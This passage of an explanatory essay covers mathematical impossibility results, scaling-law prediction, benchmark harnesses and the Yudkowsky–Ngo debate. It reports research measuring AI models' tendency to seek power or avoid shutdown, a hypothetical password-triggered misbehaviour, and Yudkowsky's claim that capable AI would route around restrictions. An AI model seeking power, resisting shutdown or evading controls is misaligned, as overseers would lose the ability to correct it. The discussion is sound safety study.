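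These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Each step in a long chain must also be very reliable. If each line is correct with probability 99.9% and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets through 1,000 swaps without error only about 37% of the time.

### Generating a language without identifying it

Written steps and reused batches give a technique more resources. Researchers studying language learning instead got around a famous limit by setting an easier goal.

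In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from examples alone. In his model a language is a set of sentences, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its sentences one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. After each sentence the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right language, even if it doesn't know it has reached that point.

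Gold proved that no learner can succeed if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one. The same argument works for a list of infinite languages, with numbers in place of sentences. Let Lₖ contain the whole numbers from −k upwards, and let L contain all whole numbers, positive and negative. The opponent first reveals numbers from L₀ (0, 1, 2, ...) until the learner names L₀, then reveals −1 and continues with numbers from L₁ until the learner names L₁, and so on. If the learner never names one of these languages, the opponent keeps revealing numbers from it, and the learner fails on that language. If the learner names each one in turn, every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is L, but the learner has changed its answer infinitely often.

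The argument applies only when every sentence the learner sees belongs to the language. Gold showed that a learner can succeed with very large classes of languages if someone also labels sentences that do not belong. The learner can then name the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far, because every wrong candidate before the right one will eventually disagree with some label. Linguists often cited Gold's theorem in debates about how children learn language, since children hear many correct sentences but get little systematic correction. The theorem gave some support to the view that children are born with restrictions on the languages they consider, because a learner may be able to identify the right language from a shorter list of candidates.

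In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's opponent but changed the task. After each example, the learner now has to output a sentence it has not seen, rather than name the language, and from some point on all these sentences must belong to the language. This is trivial in the example with whole numbers, because the learner can output a number one larger than any it has seen, which is in the language whichever one the opponent picked.

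"Language Generation in the Limit" proved that, for any numbered list of infinite languages, a learner shown sentences from one of them can eventually produce only new sentences that belong to that language. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates and removes any that lack a sentence revealed so far. Among the rest, it picks the last candidate that lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it in the list, and outputs a new sentence from it. The examples eventually eliminate every earlier candidate that does not contain the true language, and from then on the true language meets this condition. Any candidate further down the list that also meets it must lie inside the true language, so all its sentences are valid. Testing whether one infinite language lies inside another may be undecidable, but the paper also gives a version that only checks whether particular sentences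 belong to particular candidates.

However, the learner may produce only a small part of the language. In the example, once it has seen −1 or any larger number, it never outputs a negative number again, even if the language contains all of them. Later in 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for a large class of generators, Gold's obstacle applies again to most lists if the generator must cover the whole language without producing invalid sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result therefore avoids the obstacle for someone who needs valid sentences but doesn't need the generator to cover the whole language. It also sets no bound on how many examples the learner needs.

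### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. Some physicists hoped to explain this with hidden variables, unknown facts about each particle that determine every result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann offered a proof that no hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Many physicists treated the question as closed for the next thirty years.

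The difficulty is easiest to see with an electron's spin, which in suitable units is always 1 or −1, whatever direction one measures it in. Take two directions at right angles, x and y, and the diagonal direction halfway between them. In quantum mechanics the average results satisfy

diagonal average = (x average + y average) / √2.

Von Neumann assumed that a rule of this kind holds for every collection of particles, including those whose particles all have the same hidden variables. In such a collection every particle gives the same result, so the average is that result. The left side would then be 1 or −1, while the right side could only be 0, √2 or −√2. No assignment of fixed results satisfies the rule, so hidden variables are impossible if the assumption is true.

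The physicist John Bell rejected the assumption in a 1966 paper. Measuring spin along the diagonal requires turning the magnet to a new angle, so it is a separate experiment, not a combination of the other two. The individual results of three different experiments need not add up, even if their averages do.

A simple model of a single electron confirms this. The hidden variable is a number λ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A measurement at an angle a to the direction in which the electron was prepared gives 1 if λ is below (1 + cos a)/2, and −1 otherwise. The average result is then cos a, exactly as in quantum mechanics. For an electron prepared along x, the averages along x, y and the diagonal between them are 1, 0 and about 0.71, which satisfy the rule. But when λ is 0.9, the individual results in those directions are 1, −1 and −1, which violate it.

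David Bohm had published a complete hidden-variable theory in 1952, so a counterexample to von Neumann's proof existed before Bell explained what was wrong with it. The philosopher Grete Hermann had criticised the assumption that Bell later faulted in 1935, but almost nobody noticed. Historians still disagree about how much von Neumann meant to claim. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that von Neumann wanted to exclude only hidden variables that keep the structure of quantum quantities, and the proof does exclude those.

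Bell then found a limit with a much weaker assumption. Suppose two particles fly apart and two experimenters each choose one of two measurements, with results of 1 or −1. Let A₁ and A₂ be the results that the hidden variables fix for one particle, and B₁ and B₂ those for the other. If a measurement on one particle cannot affect the other, the quantity

A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

is always 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. Its average can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found values above 2. (This is a later version of the inequality that Bell published in 1964.)

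Bohm's theory survives because it allows a measurement on one particle to instantly affect the other. Someone could also deny that the experimenters' choices are independent of the hidden variables. Both are substantial claims about the world, whereas von Neumann's assumption could be dropped without making any such claim.

### What people changed

| Limit | What the proof took for granted | What people changed | Kind of escape |
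|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons cannot compute parity with small tests | Each test reads only part of the picture | They added hidden units that read all of it | Other tools |
| Gradient descent needs about d^(p−1) examples | Each example is used once | They trained on the same batch again | Other tools |
| Transformers cannot follow every series of swaps | A fixed number of layers and a single pass | They let the model write down intermediate steps | Other tools |
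| No learner can identify every language | The learner must name the language | They asked only for new valid sentences | Weaker demand |
| Hidden variables cannot reproduce quantum mechanics | Individual results add up as averages do | They dropped this requirement | Weaker assumptions about the setting |

None of these techniques got past its limit because someone found a mistake in the proof, so checking the proofs more carefully would not have shown that the limits could be avoided. Comparing their premises with what people actually did or wanted would have been more useful. For reused batches, this would have taken minutes. For perceptrons, it would have been less conclusive, because in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train the hidden units.

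Other tools usually have drawbacks, which may or may not matter. Reusing a batch has almost none, while writing out intermediate steps makes a model slower. A weaker demand is useful only if it still serves the original purpose. Producing acceptable sentences without identifying the language is enough for someone who only wants the sentences, but not for a linguist who wants the grammar. Whether one can drop an assumption about the setting depends on whether it is true, and sometimes, as with von Neumann's rule, nobody has tested it because it seems too natural to question.

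### Shannon's limit on communication

Some limits have held despite every attempt to get round them. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity, the maximum rate at which anyone can send information through it with as few errors as they like.

Suppose a channel carries bits and flips each one independently with probability 11%. Out of 1,000 bits, it will flip about 110, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ likely patterns of flips. Each message can therefore arrive as any of about 2⁵⁰⁰ different strings. If the receiver is to tell the messages apart, these sets of strings must hardly overlap. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings in total, so there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, and 1,000 transmitted bits can carry only about 500 bits of information. In general, if the channel flips bits with probability f, the capacity per transmitted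 bit is

C = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

This is a counting argument like the one for sorting, but it covers a much wider class of methods. It applies to every way of encoding and decoding messages, even with unlimited computing power. The most obvious extra tool is a return line that lets the receiver report what arrived, but Shannon proved in 1956 that this does not raise the capacity of a channel whose errors are independent.

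A weaker demand helps only a little. If the receiver accepts errors in 1% of the message bits, 1,000 transmitted bits can carry about 544 message bits instead of 500. In trisection, by contrast, accepting a tiny error makes an impossible task easy, and in Gold's problem, a change of task makes learning possible for every list of infinite languages. Looking for a compromise is much less useful when a slightly weaker demand moves the limit only slightly.

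Shannon also proved that codes exist at every rate below the capacity with an error probability as small as one likes. His proof used randomly chosen codes, which are impractical to decode, and engineers needed decades to find good replacements. Turbo codes came close to the limit in 1993, and in 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, which provably approach the capacity of channels like this one and can be encoded and decoded efficiently. A lower bound without a matching method may be too weak or too narrow, as the bounds for gradient descent were. Shannon's limit has matching codes, so no other code can do noticeably better over long messages.

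The assumption about noise is also easy to check, because engineers can measure how often a channel flips bits and whether the errors are independent. They can change the channel, for example by using a stronger signal, a wider band of frequencies or several antennas, and modern wireless networks do all of these. The new channel has a higher capacity, which engineers can calculate before building it.

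## Can measurements on easier cases predict where a technique will fail?

Engineers can calculate a channel's capacity from its measured error rate because Shannon's theorem connects the two. Most techniques have no such theorem, so people measure a technique's performance on small or easy cases and assume the pattern continues. This works well when the new cases resemble the old ones and the predicted quantity changes smoothly. It works less well for predicting whether an AI system will succeed at a particular task.

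### How long will a solver take?

In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), John Rice (not the Rice of Rice's theorem) asked how to choose the best of several existing algorithms for each new instance of a problem. To avoid running them all, one computes a few features of the instance that are quick to measure, such as its size, and looks for a rule that picks an algorithm from those features alone.

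One such rule is to predict each algorithm's running time and pick the fastest. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) tested how accurate such predictions can be for 11 algorithms and 35 collections of instances. For satisfiability formulas they used 138 features. Some are properties of the formula, such as its numbers of clauses and variables, and others record how far a solver gets in a two-second trial run. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the logarithm of the running time from these features.

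On a mixture of formulas from solver competitions, the running times of MiniSat, a popular solver, varied by almost six orders of magnitude. The better models that predicted running time were rarely wrong by more than one order of magnitude, and the best had a typical error of about a factor of three. That is accurate enough to tell a formula that takes seconds from one that takes an hour. But the test formulas came from the same collections as the training formulas, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would work on new kinds of formulas.

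Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that had not finished within an hour. At first, like most earlier researchers, they counted these runs as having taken exactly one hour, although the solver needed at least that long. Their best model became more accurate when they treated the hour as a lower bound instead.

### The peak in random 3-SAT

For some families of problems, a single feature predicts difficulty well. In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability 1/2. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, found that these formulas are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows the same pattern for MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of times the solver has to guess a variable's value peaks near 4.26 clauses per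 variable.

A short calculation helps to explain the peak. Each clause rules out one in eight of the possible assignments. With n variables and r clauses per variable, the expected number of assignments that satisfy the whole formula is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)ʳⁿ.

If r is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, the average number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost no large formula has a solution. In experiments the change comes at a lower value, about 4.26, because a few formulas with a great many solutions keep the average high. Well below 4.26, solutions are common, so a solver soon finds one. Well above it, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction fairly quickly. Near 4.26 there are few solutions or none, and the solver makes many guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

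Someone who had tested a solver only at ratios of 2 and 3 would have had little warning of the peak, and someone who had tested it up to 4.26 would have expected the difficulty to keep rising. Where the peak falls also depends on the task and the algorithm. When the task is to count solutions instead of finding one, the slowest ratio is 1.2 for one algorithm and 1.5 for another, according to *Phase Transitions in Knowledge Compilation* (2011). With two variables per clause, formulas stop having solutions at a ratio of about 1, but an efficient algorithm solves them at every ratio. Gent and Walsh (1994) also found regions where random formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard, so a good prediction of typical difficulty can still miss the hardest cases.

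The ratio of clauses to variables does not predict whether a non-random formula has a solution or how hard it is to solve. The usual formula for the mutilated 8 × 8 chessboard has a ratio of about 3.2, and the ratio stays below 3.5 for any board size. A large random 3-SAT formula with that ratio almost certainly has a solution that a solver can find quickly. But the chessboard formula has no solution, and resolution proofs of this grow exponentially as the board gets larger.

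### Scaling laws

The best-known predictions of this kind in AI are scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more parameters, training text and computation. They usually predict the model's loss, which is the average of −ln q over a large amount of text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

A common form of the law for a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is

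L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

The constants come from fitting the formula to smaller models. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers divide it between N and D in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate and the law becomes

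L = E + K/Cˢ, where s = ab/(a + b).

Suppose E is 1.7 and a and b are both 0.3, so s is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. If the first model has a loss of 2.70, models with 10 and 100 times as much compute have losses of 2.41 and 2.20.

OpenAI used a law of this form to predict the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted the curve to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and made the prediction soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run. The prediction was very accurate, which is strong evidence that loss can follow a smooth curve over a wide range of compute, although it comes from the developer's own report on a single model.

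Extrapolation can also magnify small errors. In the example above, suppose the third model's measured loss is too high by 0.02, perhaps because its training went slightly badly. The curve through the three points then has a floor of 1.89 instead of 1.70. It predicts a loss of 1.98 instead of 1.88 for a model with a thousand times more compute than the third, so the error has grown from 0.02 to 0.10.

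Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about large models from measurements on small ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from a scaling law that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, which meant that many large models had been trained on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how to adjust the training settings for small models.

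*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that these settings, called hyperparameters, matter more than anything else. One of them is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. The researchers fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

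Small models need such a long search because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of random combinations of settings brought the 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a model of 134 million. Trying four combinations therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. After a short search, the small models' measured losses are often higher than their best by amounts that depend on luck, which hides the curve.

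Lourie and colleagues warn against relying too much on the extrapolated number, even when the settings are good. They prefer to use small models to compare designs. In one test, they asked whether a transformer should normalise its internal values before or after each main block of computation, a question that took the field years to settle. Their small experiments led to the same conclusion as the field's, that normalising before each block works better as models grow.

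### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden success

Loss is an average over tokens, but most people who use a model care whether it completes a task. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer that is scored as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability q¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (−ln q) | Whole answer correct |
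|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

A model with 50% accuracy per token would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so would a somewhat better model. The scores alone would show no progress and then a rapid rise, even though accuracy per token had been improving throughout.

This example is central to a dispute about whether large models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores.

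In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most emergent abilities, the sudden jumps in performance seen as language models grow, came from the way researchers scored the answers. On arithmetic problems, scores for GPT-3 models jumped when answers had to match exactly but improved smoothly when the score counted how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even the smaller models turned out to do better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact matching.

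Their argument explains many jumps but does not always make them predictable. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten, so the jump in usefulness is real even if its cause is gradual. Predicting the jump requires a quantity that improves smoothly and a known rule connecting that quantity to success. The rule is simple for ten-token answers, but for a large program nobody knows beforehand which steps a model has to get right or how often it will correct its own mistakes. Some jumps also remain under every alternative score researchers have tried.

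To predict a model's score on multiple-choice questions, one must predict both the probability it gives the right answer and how it divides the rest among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% chooses correctly if the most probable wrong answer has 35%, but wrongly if that answer has 45%, although its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

### How often do task scores follow a curve?

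OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. It is less clear how often this works for other tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, in which performance was supposed to follow a simple function of the loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, as the loss improved, scores either fell, jumped, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or varied too much to show a clear curve.

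Results on the same task can also vary between experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different models and different numbers of answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training collections looked better.

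The 39% figure applies to these tasks and models and is not a general success rate. A narrow range of models can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues found no trend for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one group's results, but they found one in results from the other group, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Still, someone who has not checked whether a particular task follows a curve has little reason to assume it does.

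Better statistical methods can reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming a particular curve. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the average error could be low even if the method missed a few large jumps, which are often what people most want to predict.

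Predictions are also easier when developers train all the models in the same way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes work in which accuracy follows simple power laws under these conditions. Among models from different developers, performance varies widely even at similar levels of compute, partly because later training can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. A curve fitted to models trained in one way is of little use for predicting how models will perform when the training changes.

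### Predicting success one question at a time

An average score does not show which questions a model will get wrong. If all we know is that a model scored 80% on a mathematics test, we would predict an 80% chance of success on every question, from the easiest to the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make better predictions by measuring what each question demands.

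Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question, most of them for particular kinds of reasoning or knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of "5 or more". A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and also rated how hard each answer would be to guess. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and, for each model, trained a simple statistical predictor that used only the 19 ratings.

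The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they had not seen, and 0.75 when an entire benchmark was new. The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

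The decline from 0.84 to 0.75 is a reasonable estimate of how much worse the predictions get on unfamiliar questions, and it was larger for the models trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues think a more varied set of questions would reduce it. They also had too few very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at the highest level, so the scales could not show where those models stop succeeding. Each predictor also needs the model's results on thousands of questions, so it cannot predict the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet.

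One of the 18 scales measures volume. A question that contains ten simple additions, and gives credit only if all ten are right, is harder than a single addition but requires no more mathematical ability. The earlier calculation with ten tokens applies here too. A benchmark that combines many easy steps in this way can make a model look less capable at each step than it is.

### Forecasting rare outputs

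Developers may also want to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries. If the true rate of harmful answers were above about 0.3%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate just below 0.3% would still produce nearly 300 harmful answers in 100,000 queries.

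In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its probability of producing a harmful answer. A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that produced a harmless answer may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They then look at how this probability grows among the riskiest queries.

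Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The exponent is then about 2.7 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

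The method was tested on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Tests of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method based on the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

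Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how likely each was to make the model choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 0.05 on average. The test used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers note that a model may act differently when it can respond freely.

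The method predicts what happens when a model receives more queries of the same kind. It does not cover attackers who study the model and change their approach, or users who find new uses for the model. It would probably also miss a failure with a single, very specific cause. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password, all other queries may have a near-zero probability of causing the misbehavior, and even the riskiest of them contain no information about the password.

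### Failed tests and the harness

If a solver has not finished after an hour, we know only that it needs more time. Similarly, a low score on a test of an AI system shows only what the system achieved with the tools, time and instructions it had, and it might do much better with others.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, passes it information and carries out its choices. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Scores depend on how efficiently a system plays compared with people.

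ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long. The two headline scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning was set to "none".

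The effect was already visible in an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and, in long games, its record of the earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

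Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, so it compares models more fairly. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should be able to manage with it. But Astra's 62.7% on that harness was only a rather loose lower bound on how well a system built on Astra could do at these games.

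Mixing scores from different harnesses leads to false comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

High scores can mislead too. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the right choice may be easy to guess. A correct answer then doesn't show that the model has the ability the question was meant to test.

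Repeated failures with different harnesses and instructions make a limit more likely but do not prove one, as with the bookworm puzzle. This matters most for claims that a system cannot do something dangerous, because they require an upper bound on its abilities, and a failed test provides only a lower bound.

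## How reliable are experts who say an approach cannot work?

A failed test cannot show that an approach is hopeless, and for most approaches no theorem shows it either. Experts still reject some approaches before anyone has tried them, by arguing from general principles. Such arguments have worked extremely well against perpetual motion machines, but their record in AI is much more mixed.

### Rejecting a machine without finding its flaw

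For centuries inventors have designed wheels meant to turn forever, with weights that shift so that one side always seems heavier. A physicist can reject such a design without finding the mistake in it, because a wheel that drove a pump forever would produce energy from nothing. No experiment has found a process that does this.

Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, also sets exact limits on machines that do run. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that reaches this limit and can run in reverse, using work to move heat from the cold side to the hot side.

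Suppose an engine had an efficiency of 50%. From 100 joules of heat, it would produce 50 joules of work and release the other 50 on the cold side. That work could drive Carnot's engine in reverse, which would take 75 joules from the cold side and deliver 125 to the hot side. Together, the two engines would move 25 joules from cold to hot with no outside work, which never happens.

This is a reduction, like the ones that extend the halting problem to other questions. It covers engines that nobody has designed yet, because it uses only the amounts of heat and work that go in and out. The last step is an observation rather than a theorem, but people have made the observation so often that hardly anyone doubts it.

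Experts were also right about perpetual motion before they had the theory. In 1775, the Académie des Sciences stopped reviewing perpetual motion machines, along with attempts at trisection, about 70 years before physicists established that energy is conserved.

### A weaker version for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that AI systems much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and that most proposals for controlling them cannot work. He often compares these proposals to perpetual motion machines. He thinks people propose an AI that does something useful without doing something dangerous because they do not see what the two have in common.

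He thinks the common element is planning towards outcomes, which expected utility theory describes. An agent assigns a value u to every possible outcome, estimates the probability p of each outcome of an action, and picks the action with the highest total of p × u. It would therefore choose a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 over a certain outcome worth 40.

The money pump is one argument that competent agents must roughly follow this rule. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. Starting with juice, they pay for coffee, then for tea, then for juice again. They have lost three pennies and have the drink they started with, and a trader could repeat this until they had no money left.

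Yudkowsky infers that an AI trained until it can solve many new and difficult problems will tend to weigh outcomes, plan towards the ones it values, and find ways around restrictions. He gives the example of a person who wants money and, when a regulation blocks one way of making it, looks for another.

This kind of reasoning can rule out some possibilities without predicting which of the others will happen. Carnot's limit rules out an engine with 50% efficiency, but an engineer cannot use it to predict whether next year's engine will reach 30% or 35%. Yudkowsky similarly expects to answer only a few yes-or-no questions about advanced AI ahead of time.

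Yudkowsky also accepts that his case is weaker than the physicist's. In a September 2021 discussion with Ngo, he said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would reject the machine and the debate would be over. About AI, he says instead that "it sure looks like X", while staying alert for a miracle.

### Trends and causes

The main reason to prefer such principles to a measured trend is that a trend may stop when its causes change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas.

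Lucas's example was the Phillips curve, which shows that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and is one percentage point lower for each point of inflation above expectations and one point higher for each point below. If people expect 2%, the data will show unemployment of 6% with inflation of 1%, 5% with 2%, and 4% with 3%. A government might conclude that inflation of 4% would permanently reduce unemployment to 3%. Unemployment would fall to 3% at first, but it would return to 5% once people expected inflation of 4%. The data were accurate, but they came from a period when expectations were stable, and the new policy changed those expectations.

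In 2008 Yudkowsky made a similar argument about Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The trend depends on how fast human engineers work. He was willing to extend it to 2015, when people would still be designing the chips, but not to a time when much faster AI systems might design them. Scaling laws for language models can also fail when the conditions behind them change.

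The Lucas critique gives a reason to distrust an old trend, but it does not provide a new one, which requires a correct account of the causes. People can easily invent a plausible account that is wrong. Yudkowsky's test is whether the principle behind the account is simple and can be used to rederive much of what is already known, and conservation of energy easily passes.

His favourite example of reasoning from such principles is Albert Einstein, who found general relativity largely by thinking about what form a law of physics could take. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong track, and left it partly because his calculations did not fit the orbit of Mercury. Principles narrowed his search a great deal, but he still needed an observation to find his mistake. There may be no such observation for an AI system that does not exist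 yet.

### Should the principles have predicted something?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that people had made in advance with expected utility theory. He argued that a theory so powerful on questions nobody can check yet should also be useful on questions people can check. Evolution and probability theory have both led to many surprising predictions.

Yudkowsky replied that the theory does make predictions, but they are so basic that they seem like common sense. It predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and act on both. He also said that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that everyone has already seen what they produce. In his view, people who refuse to draw conclusions from these examples rely instead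 on other theories they have not tested or even stated.

Ngo was not satisfied, because people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have. He thinks advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this mistake.

Ngo's objection seems right to me as far as the strongest claims are concerned.

Nearly every theory of the mind is compatible with people wanting some things more than others, so the fact that they do is weak evidence for this one. The theory also excludes less than it seems to, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, argued in 2018. For example, an AI that always obeys its user maximises a function that equals 1 when it obeys and 0 when it does not. Ruling out such an AI requires a further claim about which values training tends to produce, and Yudkowsky makes one. When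 Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money out of honour, Yudkowsky answered that training for other outcomes would not produce a sense of honour unless honour helped to achieve them. Researchers can at least look for evidence about this claim in the systems they have.

Yudkowsky has also described a mistake he made in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that an AI could become extremely powerful by repeatedly improving its own design. AI then did advance quickly, but mainly because developers trained networks with far more computing power. Yudkowsky says he was right about self-improvement, but that something more boring happened first. He compares this to a company that worries about how to serve a million users but fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to build the product. Ngo replied that the argument relied on an unstated premise that nothing else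 would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Similarly, reusing data made the lower bounds for one-pass training less relevant.

### Can an outsider check?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that understanding expected utility as he does would take exercises he does not know how to prescribe. He suggested that finding ways to pump money out of a few dozen badly designed agents might be a start. It is hard for outsiders to judge his view from this answer, because someone with a worthless theory could give the same one.

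Some readers of the exchange defended Yudkowsky. They argued that if an inventor claims to have built a perpetual motion machine, we expect him to explain where the energy comes from, without first asking physicists for new predictions. Critics, they said, should likewise name a specific difference between advanced AI and the cases the theory already covers. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because people have also claimed that AI is deeply connected to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics, and nobody has time to refute all these claims. He was asking what outsiders should believe, which may differ from what Yudkowsky should believe.

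Outsiders don't have to trust anyone's intuition about thermodynamics, because engineers have used it for about two centuries to design engines and refrigerators that work as calculated. Expected utility theory has no comparable record for predicting how trained AI systems behave.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, tried to start a record of predictions by offering to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and GPT-3 caught people who expect smooth progress off guard. Christiano said that such a remark makes sense only if Yudkowsky's own view had predicted these events better.

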